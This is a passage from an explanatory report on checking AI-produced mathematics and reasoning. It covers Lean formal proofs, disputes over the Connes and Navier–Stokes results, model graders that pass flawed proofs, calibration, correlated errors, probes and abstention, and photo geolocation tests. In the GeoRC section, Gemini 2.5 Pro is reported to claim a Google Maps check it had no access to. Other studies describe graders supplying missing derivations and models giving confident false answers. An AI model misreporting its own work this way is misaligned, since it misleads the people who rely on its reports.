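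Other mathematicians repeated the work. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein describes compiling the project on university servers, scanning its source for unproved assumptions, and running an independent kernel, which found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the main results depend on.

None of these checks required anyone to follow the argument. Every checker would have to miss a mistake in the proof, and experts would have to have missed any mismatch between the short public statement and the intended theorem. This is much stronger evidence than a referee can give for a proof of even a few dozen pages.

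### The Connes rigidity conjecture

Two disputes in autumn 2026 were about how Lean code related to what OpenAI said it had proved. The first concerned one of OpenAI's ten August results, a counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes.

A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining them. Mathematicians can build an algebra from a group, and different groups sometimes give the same algebra. For example, the binary numbers 00, 01, 10 and 11 form one group when added with carrying, dropping any carry beyond two digits, and another when added without carrying. The groups differ because 01 + 01 is 10 in the first, while every element added to itself gives 00 in the second. But the algebra built from either group using complex numbers is four separate copies of the complex numbers.

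Connes conjectured that this loss of information never happens with a related construction, the group von Neumann algebra, when the group is infinite and satisfies two conditions known as ICC and property (T). OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture by constructing infinitely many different groups of this kind with the same algebra.

Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, explains that each group in OpenAI's basic pair combines the same fixed group with a different commutative group. In the first commutative group, combining any element with itself gives the identity. The second has elements that give the identity only when four copies are combined. In the fixed group, no element except the identity gives the identity however many copies are combined, so the difference survives in the combined groups. They therefore can't be the same group, even though their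 algebras match.

In a September paper, Nielsen called the disproof invalid. According to the abstract, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mathstodon, Nielsen traced the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean and found "two independent paths to failure". Nielsen also formalized both objections in Lean and concluded that the conjecture was still open.

If Lean is sound, two theorems it accepts can't contradict each other. Nielsen's objections and OpenAI's theorem could both pass the checker only if at least one of them didn't mean what its author thought. The disagreement was therefore about what the definitions mean, and more compiling would not have settled it.

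Other mathematicians' work makes the objection weak. Weisstein's MathWorld entry, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, lists the conjecture as disproved and credits OpenAI's counterexample. Zhou had assembled a different counterexample by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. Much of the construction came from GPT-5.6 Sol and other AI tools. Zhou's two groups have the same components and differ only in how one component acts on the other. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, hosted by Anthropic, gives another pair. The conjecture would still be open only if all of these constructions failed.

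### Two objections to the Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite somewhere within a finite time. It released a Lean proof along with the written one (Cook, 2026, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*).

Hansen (2026) objects in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof does not match the written proof. Reed (2026), writing for the news site El-Balad.com, reports that the mismatch centres on one lemma, where m + 4 became m + 5.

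Suppose, as a smaller example of such a mismatch, that a paper says n² + n is always even because n² and n are both even. That reason is false for odd n. If the paper comes with the Lean proof above, the theorem is still proved, but the Lean proof does not support the paper's argument. Hansen's objection is of this kind. It gives fluid dynamicists reason to check the written proof before they learn from it or reuse its lemmas, but it does not affect the theorem in Lean. Three days after the date of Hansen's paper, Hales still listed blow-up with an external force among the formalized theorems.

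Hansen also proves that, in general, resolving ambiguities in mathematical writing, which a faithful translation requires, is harder than the halting problem. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, but people can often tell whether a particular program does. Similarly, Hansen's result rules out a translator that gets every text right, but it does not prevent an expert from checking a particular statement.

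The other objection is about which problem OpenAI's model solved. Its proof makes the fluid blow up by applying an external force, something like gravity but with a contrived formula. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that most experts think of the problem without such a force. But the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, published an official description in 2000 that allows a force in one of its options. The mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett that "the Clay Problem is settled", but that the main problem for the equations is not.

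Three mathematicians then proved that OpenAI's method can't be extended to the problem without a force. Specialists accept that OpenAI's theorem answers the official question, so they aren't disputing the accuracy of a translation, but they would have preferred an answer to a different question. A checker can't resolve that disagreement, and a model that searches for any valid solution may solve the version that people find less interesting.

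### Cost and coverage

Until recently, formal proofs were rare because they took so much labour to write. Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, estimates that formalizing his proof took about 20 person-years and 500,000 lines. AI systems can now translate written mathematics into Lean, a process researchers call autoformalization. In September 2026, Anthropic's agents formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that by November, the company said the job would take 30 hours.

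The Fermat proof has 13 million lines, but line counts exaggerate how much mathematics AI-written code contains. When the company Math Inc. formalized a proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions, people later cut its roughly 500,000 lines to about 200,000. Long code also takes more computing resources to check. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile the Fermat proof, and he declined to vouch for it until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

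The quality of formalizations has varied. Meta claimed in May to have formalized 26 textbooks, but Quanta Magazine describes the result as riddled with errors. Independent experts were satisfied with Axiom's formalization, announced in November, of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge online textbook of algebraic geometry and two other bodies of work. While formalizing the classification, Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. Nie and colleagues' audit of OpenAI's preprints similarly found mistakes in every paper but no wrong main conclusions. Formalization is therefore a good way to find errors that experts missed, though most turn out to be harmless.

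Another formal proof, completed by 10 November, settled doubts about a result Harald Helfgott announced in 2013, that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. Helfgott's first version had problems, and the corrected argument ran to more than 500 pages, which made it hard to check in full.

Some Lean experts want formalization to slow down. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort but worry about calls to formalize everything as quickly as possible. They warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. One risk, illustrated by the finite simple groups, is that new theorems will build on definitions nobody has checked, and a mistake in one definition would carry into every statement that uses it.

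### Whether a proof must give understanding

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede accept that formal proofs can be checked mechanically but deny that this is enough. They argue that mathematicians value proofs because a reader can, in principle, go through one and see why the theorem is true without trusting anyone else. For that, a proof has to be intelligible and shareable. On this view, 17 million lines of Lean fall short even if every line is correct. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish, and would probably still not understand the argument.

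In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results Lean has verified, but considers this belief basically an appeal to authority. He argues that mathematicians build their intuition by trying to refute a claim and finding out why they can't, and that a Lean certificate lets them skip that work.

Hales, writing before the Riemann proof appeared, instead gives priority to the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". Someone who needs a theorem for a calculation or another proof needs it to be true, but can use it without knowing why it is. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, compares this to using software that recognises cats or wins at chess even though nobody can explain what the numbers inside it mean.

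Mathematicians also relied on theorems they did not fully understand long before AI. Quanta Magazine notes that no one had fully understood the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which is spread over tens of thousands of pages. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that ordinary proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes. If a proof has to give one reader the whole argument, some famous human proofs fail too. De Toffoli and Duede's case is stronger as an account of what mathematicians want from a proof than as a reason to doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is settled.

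Mathematicians can also come to understand a result later, using the formal proof as a guide. Rubinstein posted a 164-page explanation the day after Alpöge's release, written with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, and expanded it to 265 pages a day later. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen statements in classical language, which it does not yet prove. People who want to know why the hypothesis is true therefore have a much shorter, though incomplete, argument to study.

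## Model graders, stated confidence and abstention as checks

Many proofs that models write have no Lean version, and experts don't have time to read them all, so researchers use other language models as graders. Researchers also look for warning signs in the model that wrote the proof, such as low confidence or an answer that changes between attempts.

Suppose a grader reads twenty proofs, half of which are flawed:

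| | Grader rejects | Grader accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 flawed proofs | 6 | 4 |
| 10 correct proofs | 2 | 8 |

Recall is the share of flawed proofs that the grader rejects, here 6 of 10, or 60%. The grader accepts the other four flawed proofs, so its false acceptance rate is 40%. Precision is the share of its rejections that are justified, here 6 of 8, or 75%. A grader that rejected every proof would have perfect recall but only 50% precision, because only half the proofs are flawed.

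Some studies measure recall by individual errors instead of whole proofs. A grader that finds one of two fatal errors in a proof then has a recall of 50%, even though it correctly rejects the proof.

### How often graders accept flawed proofs

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) had five models write proofs for 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. Forty-eight experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking the proofs, and a mark of at least 0.9 out of 1 counted as a pass. Seven models then marked the same proofs.

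| Grader | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | (the standard) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

DeepSeek-V3 also failed 12.3% of the proofs that the experts passed. Its overall pass rate is close to the experts' only because these errors partly offset the flawed proofs it passed. In a batch of 1,000 proofs with the same mix, it would fail about 83 good proofs and pass about 128 flawed ones. About 18% of the proofs it passed would then be flawed, and a developer who compared only the pass rates would not notice.

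The experts took marks off for broken logic, false premises and missing assumptions, while the model graders often gave partial credit for a persuasive structure. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max, but not GPT-5.2 Pro, also gave slightly higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting.

The graders' bias depended on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's marks were on average 0.36 higher than the experts'. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's and Grok 4's were about 0.15 lower. Gonzalez and colleagues think this is because experts in complex analysis accept routine steps that aren't written out, while the models mark them down. If they are right, model graders penalise some harmless leaps as well as missing some important ones.

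### Bad arguments with right answers

A grader can also go wrong by solving the problem itself and checking only that the answers match. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, designed a test that defeats this shortcut. They took maths problems with correct solutions, mostly from GSM8K and MATH, and spoiled the reasoning in one of four ways while keeping the right answer:

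- They removed a necessary premise from the question.
- They shuffled the steps of the solution.
- They deleted an essential step.
- They had a model write a circular argument for the answer.

Nine models marked the spoiled solutions from 0 to 3, after seeing six marked examples. Any mark below 3 counted as detecting the flaw. Each model could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems, but OpenAI's o1 detected only 25.2% of the flaws and GPT-5 detected 51.6%. The best, Claude Fable 5, detected 83.4%. When a solution had a wrong answer as well as bad reasoning, every model marked it down at least 97.4% of the time.

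Sun and colleagues gave similar tasks to 195 American adults, who solved 80.8% of the problems and noticed 74.5% of the flaws, a much smaller gap between solving and grading than the models had. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because people saw only grade-school problems, while the models also graded solutions to competition problems, which were harder for them.

Deleting an essential step from a solution produces a leap. All the models did poorly at grading these solutions, and people did little better than chance. The instructions explained that a missing step is a flaw, but the problems were easy enough for a grader to fill in the step without noticing. The result may therefore apply less to research proofs, where the missing step can be the hardest part.

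In one problem, Jeff has twice as many toy cars as trucks and 60 vehicles in total. The spoiled solution asserted that there are 20 trucks, citing an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with reasoning equivalent to t + 2t = 60, an equation the solution did not contain. The solution never derived the 20, and the grader supplied the derivation. The case is still arguable, because the solution did mention that 20 and its double make 60.

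To test whether the right answer caused the leniency, Sun and colleagues added 1 to the final answer in spoiled solutions that four open models had accepted. The verdict changed in 50% to 87% of cases, depending on the model. They got similar results when they left the text unchanged and replaced only the model's internal activity at the answer. The changed verdicts alone don't show that the models had begun to notice the bad reasoning, because a good grader would also reject a wrong answer. But the models' written explanations also became more critical of the steps.

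This bias matters even when researchers know the correct answer. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) found in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* that models often wrote elegant-looking but wrong proofs when they failed to solve a problem. To filter these out, they had a small model, gpt-oss-120b, check the final answer and then check that the solution was complete. The filter was judged right on 93.5% of 200 solutions, but the judge was another model, GPT-5.4, and people reviewed only the cases where the two models disagreed. They would have missed any flawed solution that both models accepted because its final answer was right.

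A purported proof of a true theorem always ends with the right conclusion, even if its reasoning is wrong, so a grader that is lenient towards right answers may be lenient towards any such proof.

### Checking one claim at a time

A grader may do better if it has less to read at once. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, rewrite a proof so that it has the structure of a formal proof but stays in ordinary mathematical language. The method has four steps:

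1. A model splits the proof into blocks. Each block states its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them, and the model records which blocks rely on which others. It can also compare the result with the original proof and correct any differences.
2. A model checks each block separately. It may assume that the conclusions of the blocks it relies on are correct, but it has to check that their premises hold.
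3. A model reviews the reported errors, discards harmless ones such as typos, and gives a verdict.
4. The system can repeat the process several times and reject the proof if any run finds an error.

In one olympiad solution, an early result showed that a set S can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. That doesn't follow, because {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. The two statements were far apart in the original proof, but the rewritten block put them next to each other, and the checker flagged the leap.

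Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on 16 proofs from First Proof's June round, in which referees had found 24 errors. A single run found about 16 of the errors (a recall of 0.66), while the same model grading the proofs directly found about 13 (0.54). Precision was 0.77 with the method and 0.76 without it, so the method didn't raise more false alarms for each error found. The difference is only about three errors, and the researchers had left out proofs on which the referees disagreed.

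They also tested it on 100 research papers with 109 errors that their authors later disclosed. With a smaller model, both methods missed roughly 40% of these errors even after eight runs. Both methods also flagged several errors per paper that matched none of the disclosed ones, though some may have been real.

The rewriting is a weak point because a model could fix a flawed step or introduce a new error while translating. Results on competition proofs were worse without the comparison with the original.

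### Saving experts' time without losing correct proofs

OSVerify, which Nie and colleagues used to find mistakes in eleven OpenAI preprints, also examines a proof in parts, but its models always see the whole proof. The model that flags errors searches the full text, then its two parts, and then smaller parts of those. The model that checks the flagged errors judges each one several times, and OSVerify rejects the proof if that model finds the same error real and serious often enough.

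The design assumes that checking a specific complaint is easier than finding an error in a long proof. Nie and colleagues tested this using AUC, the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The model gpt-oss-120b reached 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged specific complaints.

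Correct solutions to hard problems are rare, so losing one is expensive. Nie and colleagues therefore limit the share of correct proofs that the system may reject, for example to 5%, and then try to reject as many wrong ones as possible. They call this one-sided verification. If a share p of the proofs is correct, the number that an expert has to read for each correct one that survives is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f)),

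where r is the share of wrong proofs that the system rejects and f is the share of correct proofs that it rejects.

On research problems from First Proof, with each method allowed to reject at most 5% of correct proofs, an ordinary grader that voted 16 times rejected 35.9% of the wrong ones. OSVerify rejected 58.0%, and 62.3% after the researchers trained the model that judges the complaints. If 5% of the proofs are correct, an expert would read about 14 of the remaining proofs for each correct one after ordinary voting, 9 after OSVerify, and 8 or 9 after the trained version.

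Nie and colleagues found that OSVerify reduced the number of wrong proofs left for experts by 46% on average across all their tests, or 57% with training. They deliberately used weak models to imitate problems too hard for the grader to solve. They set the rejection thresholds using the same proofs they used to measure the results, so the system could reject more than 5% of correct proofs on new problems.

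### Judging a solution by what it helps solve

To grade a solution, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, show it to a model as a worked example and measure how often the model then solves related problems with known answers. They don't have the model look for errors in the solution. A correct solution should contain a method that the model can reuse.

For example, suppose nobody knew the chance that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table are in consecutive seats. One solution correctly counts ten groups of three consecutive seats. Another counts only eight, as if the people were sitting in a row. A researcher who knows that the answer for twelve people is 12/220 could show each solution to a model and ask it about twelve people. A model that copies the first method gets 12/220, while one that copies the second gets 10/220.

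Son and colleagues collected 70 research-level questions from faculty mathematicians, with up to two related problems for each. Each question had nine model-written solutions, four of them correct. When gpt-oss-120b graded the solutions directly, its scores separated correct from incorrect ones with an AUC of 0.714. Their new method, using the same model, raised the AUC to 0.796. The improvement was much smaller for the largest Qwen model they tested, from 0.695 to 0.714.

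The method was good at catching leaps. Son and colleagues examined 112 wrong solutions that gpt-oss-120b had rated above average when grading directly but that scored below average on the new test. Of these, 80 skipped steps that a reader would need to reconstruct the argument, 77 contained incorrect reasoning, and 35 relied on a named result without deriving it or stating its conditions. These solutions looked convincing to a grader but probably gave the model little it could use.

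A correct solution can also be too brief to help. With the same Qwen model, only 52% of correct solutions written by models scored above average, compared with 90% under direct grading. The related problems must be at the right level of difficulty, because a model solves easy ones and fails very hard ones whatever example it sees. On competition problems, direct grading worked better than the new method. For an open problem, someone would first have to find similar problems with known answers.

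### Stated confidence

Asking a model to estimate its own chances takes much less work than any of these methods. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then worked on them until the start of September.

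The researchers removed eight problems that already had solutions and five that were badly stated. On the remaining 87, the model's probabilities implied that it would solve about 54. It solved nine, with proofs in Lean, though a few of the proofs assume some geometric facts.

| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) | 47.7 points |
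| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) | 56.8 points |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) | 54.8 points |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) | 45.0 points |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 (0%) | 90.0 points |

Expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of problems in each band:

(42 × 47.7 + 19 × 56.8 + 17 × 54.8 + 8 × 45.0 + 1 × 90.0) / 87 = 51.3 points.

A perfectly calibrated model would score zero, but so would a model that gave every problem a 10.3% chance and solved nine of the 87. The second model's estimates would not help in choosing which problem to try.

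ChatGPT's estimates were far too high, but they helped with that choice. Their AUC was 0.714, so a problem it solved usually had a higher estimate than one it didn't. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time should start with the problems that the model rates highest, but should not expect it to solve most of them. There were only nine successes, so the size of this advantage is uncertain.

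ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested confidence in answers that the models had already chosen. Fifteen models answered 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and gave a probability of being right. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% scores

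0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, where lower is better, about the same as the one human volunteer. Five of the fifteen models did worse than the guesser, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly and would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. Its better score means its stated confidence helped separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

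A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whether the answer is presented as its own or a user's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) had models rate their confidence in each of four options. Only one option could be right, so the ratings should have added up to 100%. When the options appeared as the model's own answers, the total was between 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. When they appeared as a user's answers, the total was lower but still too high, between 135% and 243%.

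*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found that four families of open models were more confident in facts they had invented than in correct answers, with AUCs between 0.28 and 0.36, where 0.5 is chance. Training can help with this kind of failure. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model trained to report its confidence still made errors, but it gave most of them low confidence.

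### Why agreement is weak evidence

People often ask a model the same question several times and trust an answer that it gives repeatedly. This can expose random errors, which rarely match, but it misses systematic errors, which produce the same wrong answer each time.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, studied 265,000 answers to graduate-level science questions and competition maths problems, with 50 answers per case. On the science questions, models agreed strongly with themselves in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that agreement was a poor substitute for asking a model how confident it was, because separate attempts often repeated the same error.

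Asking different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. With three wrong options, random errors would match a third of the time, but on one large set of results the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more alike between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. Checking one model's answer against another's may therefore become less useful as models improve.

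A majority vote can be less accurate than a single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions about Colombian law correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

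Averaging models' estimates has the same problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate quantities. If their biases had been independent, averaging would have reduced the bias by a factor of 3.87. On two of the four sets of questions, it barely reduced the bias, by factors of 1.00 and 1.04.

The figures in *QEDBENCH* imply that GPT-5.2 Pro accepts about 91% of good proofs and 38% of flawed ones. If half the proofs in a batch are good, a proof it accepts has a 71% chance of being good. When three such graders all accept a proof, that chance rises to 93% if their mistakes are unrelated, but stays at 71% if they always make the same mistakes.

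Disagreement is more informative, because if two answers to a question with one right answer conflict, at least one is wrong, and an expert then knows where to look.

### Reading a model's internal activity

A model's internal activity may contain information about its mistakes that its output doesn't state. Researchers look for this information by training a probe, a small classifier that uses the internal activity to predict, for example, whether an answer is right.

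Probes can work well on problems like those used to train them. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reports an AUC above 0.9 for a probe of a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME competition problems. But a probe could do well just by detecting hard problems, on which the model is more likely to fail.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested for this in models that reuse the same layers several times. Early in the reasoning, the probe added little to what the question's difficulty already predicted. It could still help tell right from wrong answers to the same question, where difficulty can't explain the difference.

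In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used probes to read the model's internal activity after it had received the question but before it had written anything. The probes, trained on trivia, predicted success on other kinds of factual questions better than the model's stated confidence did. Their predictions were much worse on questions that needed mathematical reasoning. A model may recognise a fact it knows as soon as it reads the question, while its success on a maths problem can depend on steps it has yet to take.

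Probes may also fail on flaws that the model itself misses, where people need them most. Sun and colleagues trained a probe to detect spoiled reasoning in solutions that gpt-oss-20b was grading. It was about 89% accurate when the model's own verdict was right, but less than 50% accurate on spoiled solutions that the model had accepted. In the training examples, the right label always matched the model's verdict, so the probe may have learned only to predict the verdict. But when the researchers added accepted spoiled solutions to the training data, the probe still did no better than chance on them. A simple probe may have little to find when the model has missed the flaw.

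Only people with access to a model's internal activity can use a probe. For most leading models, that means the developer.

### Declining to answer

A model that abstained whenever it lacked a sound argument would make the other checks less necessary. AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tests part of this ability. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes the benchmark as drawing on 20 datasets and covering six reasons a question can be unanswerable. One is a missing premise, as in the round-table problem if it didn't say how many people are at the table. The benchmark also includes answerable questions, so a model can't do well by always abstaining.

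The main result, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues summarise it, was that training a model to reason can make it abstain less and give confident false answers instead. A language model decides whether each response counts as an abstention. Its instructions, reproduced in *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), include the correct label for whether the question calls for one, which could influence its decision.

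Later studies found the same pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models with versions of the same models trained only to follow instructions. The reasoning models did worse on unanswerable questions relative to answerable ones. They also wrote at least as much reasoning for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones, so a long chain of thought does not show that a model has detected missing information.

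*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models on robot instructions, each paired with an image. The models abstained in 41.3% of cases where the object in the instruction was missing, but in only 2.6% of cases where the instruction could refer to several objects. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning level made it abstain less often.

These tests mostly concern questions with something wrong in them. In open mathematics, the question is usually clear but the model doesn't have a proof, and recent models seem better at admitting this. GPT-6 Astra claimed no proofs of the false statements in BrokenArXiv's August edition. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra ended its work on 75 of Khaitan and colleagues' conjectures with partial progress and no claimed solution, though it had given each at least a 50% chance of being solved. A separate instance of the model had to check any claimed solution before the researchers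 accepted it, which may partly explain why the model claimed none for these 75.

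## Leaps outside mathematics and how readers judge them

Conclusions outside mathematics rarely come with a checkable proof, but people can look up whether some of them are true. For example, every photograph was taken in one place, and the photographer usually knows where. Researchers can therefore show a model a picture with few clues and measure how often its leap to a location is right.

### Locating photographs

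In 2025, people began testing OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on GeoGuessr, a game where players guess the location of a Google Street View image. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported that o3 had recognised a beach in Monterey, California, from little more than sand, surf and a kite. The blogger Scott Alexander then tested o3 on six pictures for Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*. Five were personal photographs that were not online. Alexander removed hidden location data by pasting screenshots into a drawing program, and flipped the pictures to make them harder to match to Street View.

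| Picture | True location | o3's first guess |
|---|---|---|
| Featureless plain | Texas–New Mexico border | The right region, about 110 miles off |
| Rocks and an invented flag | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Correct |
| Dormitory room | Sonoma State University, California | Ohio State University |
| Close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | Pacific Northwest |
| Brown river water | The Mekong in Thailand | The Ganges in India |
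| House | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

o3 did better on a picture of a bare plain than on one of a whole house, so how hard a picture looked was a poor guide to whether o3 would get it right. Alexander also thought o3 had settled on the plain's location too quickly and on too little evidence.

The river picture gave a rough test of one of o3's stated reasons. o3 ranked the Mekong only fourth, explaining that dams upstream had recently turned the lower river from brown to blue-green. But the photograph was from 2008. When Alexander supplied the year and ran the prompt again, o3 ranked the Mekong first, though it chose the wrong stretch of the river. The change in ranking is what one would expect if the stated reason had influenced the original order, but a single rerun could also have changed the order by chance.

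Sam Patterson, a strong GeoGuessr player, played five rounds against o3. Willison's *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* reports that o3 narrowly won on points but had the better guess in only two rounds. Patterson also put false coordinates into the image files, and o3 detected that a point in suburban Bangkok didn't fit a scene from the Andes. Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player* quotes Patterson's view that most of what o3 wrote about signs and road lines was accurate, though a web search probably helped it in one round.

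Other people got worse results. One reader in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* tried five photographs, and o3 put one on the wrong continent even after a hint. In another, it quickly identified France from details such as the makes of cars, but it was slow to work out a shop name that was partly hidden in two places, which the reader thought a person would do instantly.

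### Hit rates and borrowed clues

Larger tests give more reliable hit rates. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 5,000 street-level images. Gemini 3.8 Flash named the right country for 66.4% of them, and GPT-6.1 Sol for 57.9%. On a separate set of 4,536 photographs from Flickr, Gemini came within a kilometre of the true location 24.3% of the time, and GPT 17.2%.

Specialised geolocation programs had seemed better than these general models. But 98% of the street-level test images came from photographers whose other pictures were in the programs' training or reference data. When Jiang and colleagues removed this overlap, PLONK, previously the best program, identified the correct country for 46.9% of images, down from 73.6%. Removing the same number of images at random made almost no difference.

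The simplest program copies the location of the most similar picture in its database. For 62,915 test images, that picture was by the same photographer, and the program got the country right 93% of the time. When it had to use the best match by another photographer, it was right 48% of the time. It was partly recognising photographers' cameras and habits rather than places. This is much like the contamination of mathematics tests, except that the program only needs to have seen the photographer's other pictures, not the test picture itself.

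More reasoning and more searching do not reliably improve the guesses. *Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 810 images. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 56.3% overall. Web search lowered GPT-4o's score on country questions by 13.2%, but searching helped on street-level questions, where the pictures had more clues to search for. The models also did much better on images from YouTube videos, mostly of Europe and America, than on images from the Chinese site Bilibili. A hit rate measured in one region may therefore not hold in another.

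### Did the stated clues matter?

A model can correctly identify where a scene is and still explain its answer badly. For *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026), three leading GeoGuessr players, including the 2025 world champion, wrote down the clues they used to locate 500 scenes. A language model then scored how well other explanations matched theirs. The F1 score combines the share of a model's clues that match an expert's with the share of the expert's clues that the model mentions.

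| Source of the explanation | Right country | Match with experts' clues (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 90–97% | 56.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.2% | 43.4 |
| GPT-5 | 88.4% | 42.3 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 58.4% | 24.0 |
| Model told the location but shown no picture | n/a | 18.1 |

Llama's explanations were not much closer to the experts' than those of a model that had not seen the picture. The stronger models were much better, but they also made things up. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly placed one scene in Ukraine and claimed that a search on Google Maps had confirmed the exact location, although it had no access to Google Maps. A reader would probably take that invented check as the best evidence in the explanation.

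The experts matched one another's clues only moderately well, because a scene often contains several sets of clues that are each enough to identify it. A model can therefore score low because it used different clues rather than because it gave false reasons. To find out whether a clue affected the answer, researchers have to change the clue and see whether the answer changes.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GeoCloak*, did this to help people hide where their photographs come from. They had o3 list the clues in 172 pictures, edited one clue in each, and asked o3 for the location again. (The experiment also covered other models, which had no part in choosing the edits.)

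| Change to the picture | o3 names the right city |
|---|---|
| None | 28.6% |
| Cover the chosen clue | 25.4% |
| Remove the clue and fill in the background | 22.1% |
| Add a misleading clue | 13.2% |

In one picture, o3 identified Columbus, Ohio, mainly from a Tiffany & Co. shopfront. It still answered Columbus after the researchers removed the shopfront, but when they added a plaque naming the Cuban writer José Martí, it guessed Florida.

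Covering a clue made little difference, but that doesn't show that o3's explanations were false. If a shopfront and a style of paving both point to Columbus, either is enough to identify the city. The test was also partial, because Xu and colleagues chose which clues to cover mainly by how small they were and gave o3's own rating of their relevance a weight of 20%. The added clues are better evidence, because they show that o3 uses the kind of detail it mentions and that one false detail can outweigh several true ones.

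A user's words can have the same effect. In *GeoContext*, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave five models street photographs with a true but vague hint, such as "I took this near X", where X was between half a kilometre and six kilometres away. The models relied on the hint almost as much when X was far away as when it was near. When the picture had few legible clues, their typical error equalled the distance to X, so they were in effect repeating the hint. Warning them that the user might be mistaken helped only when the picture was legible.

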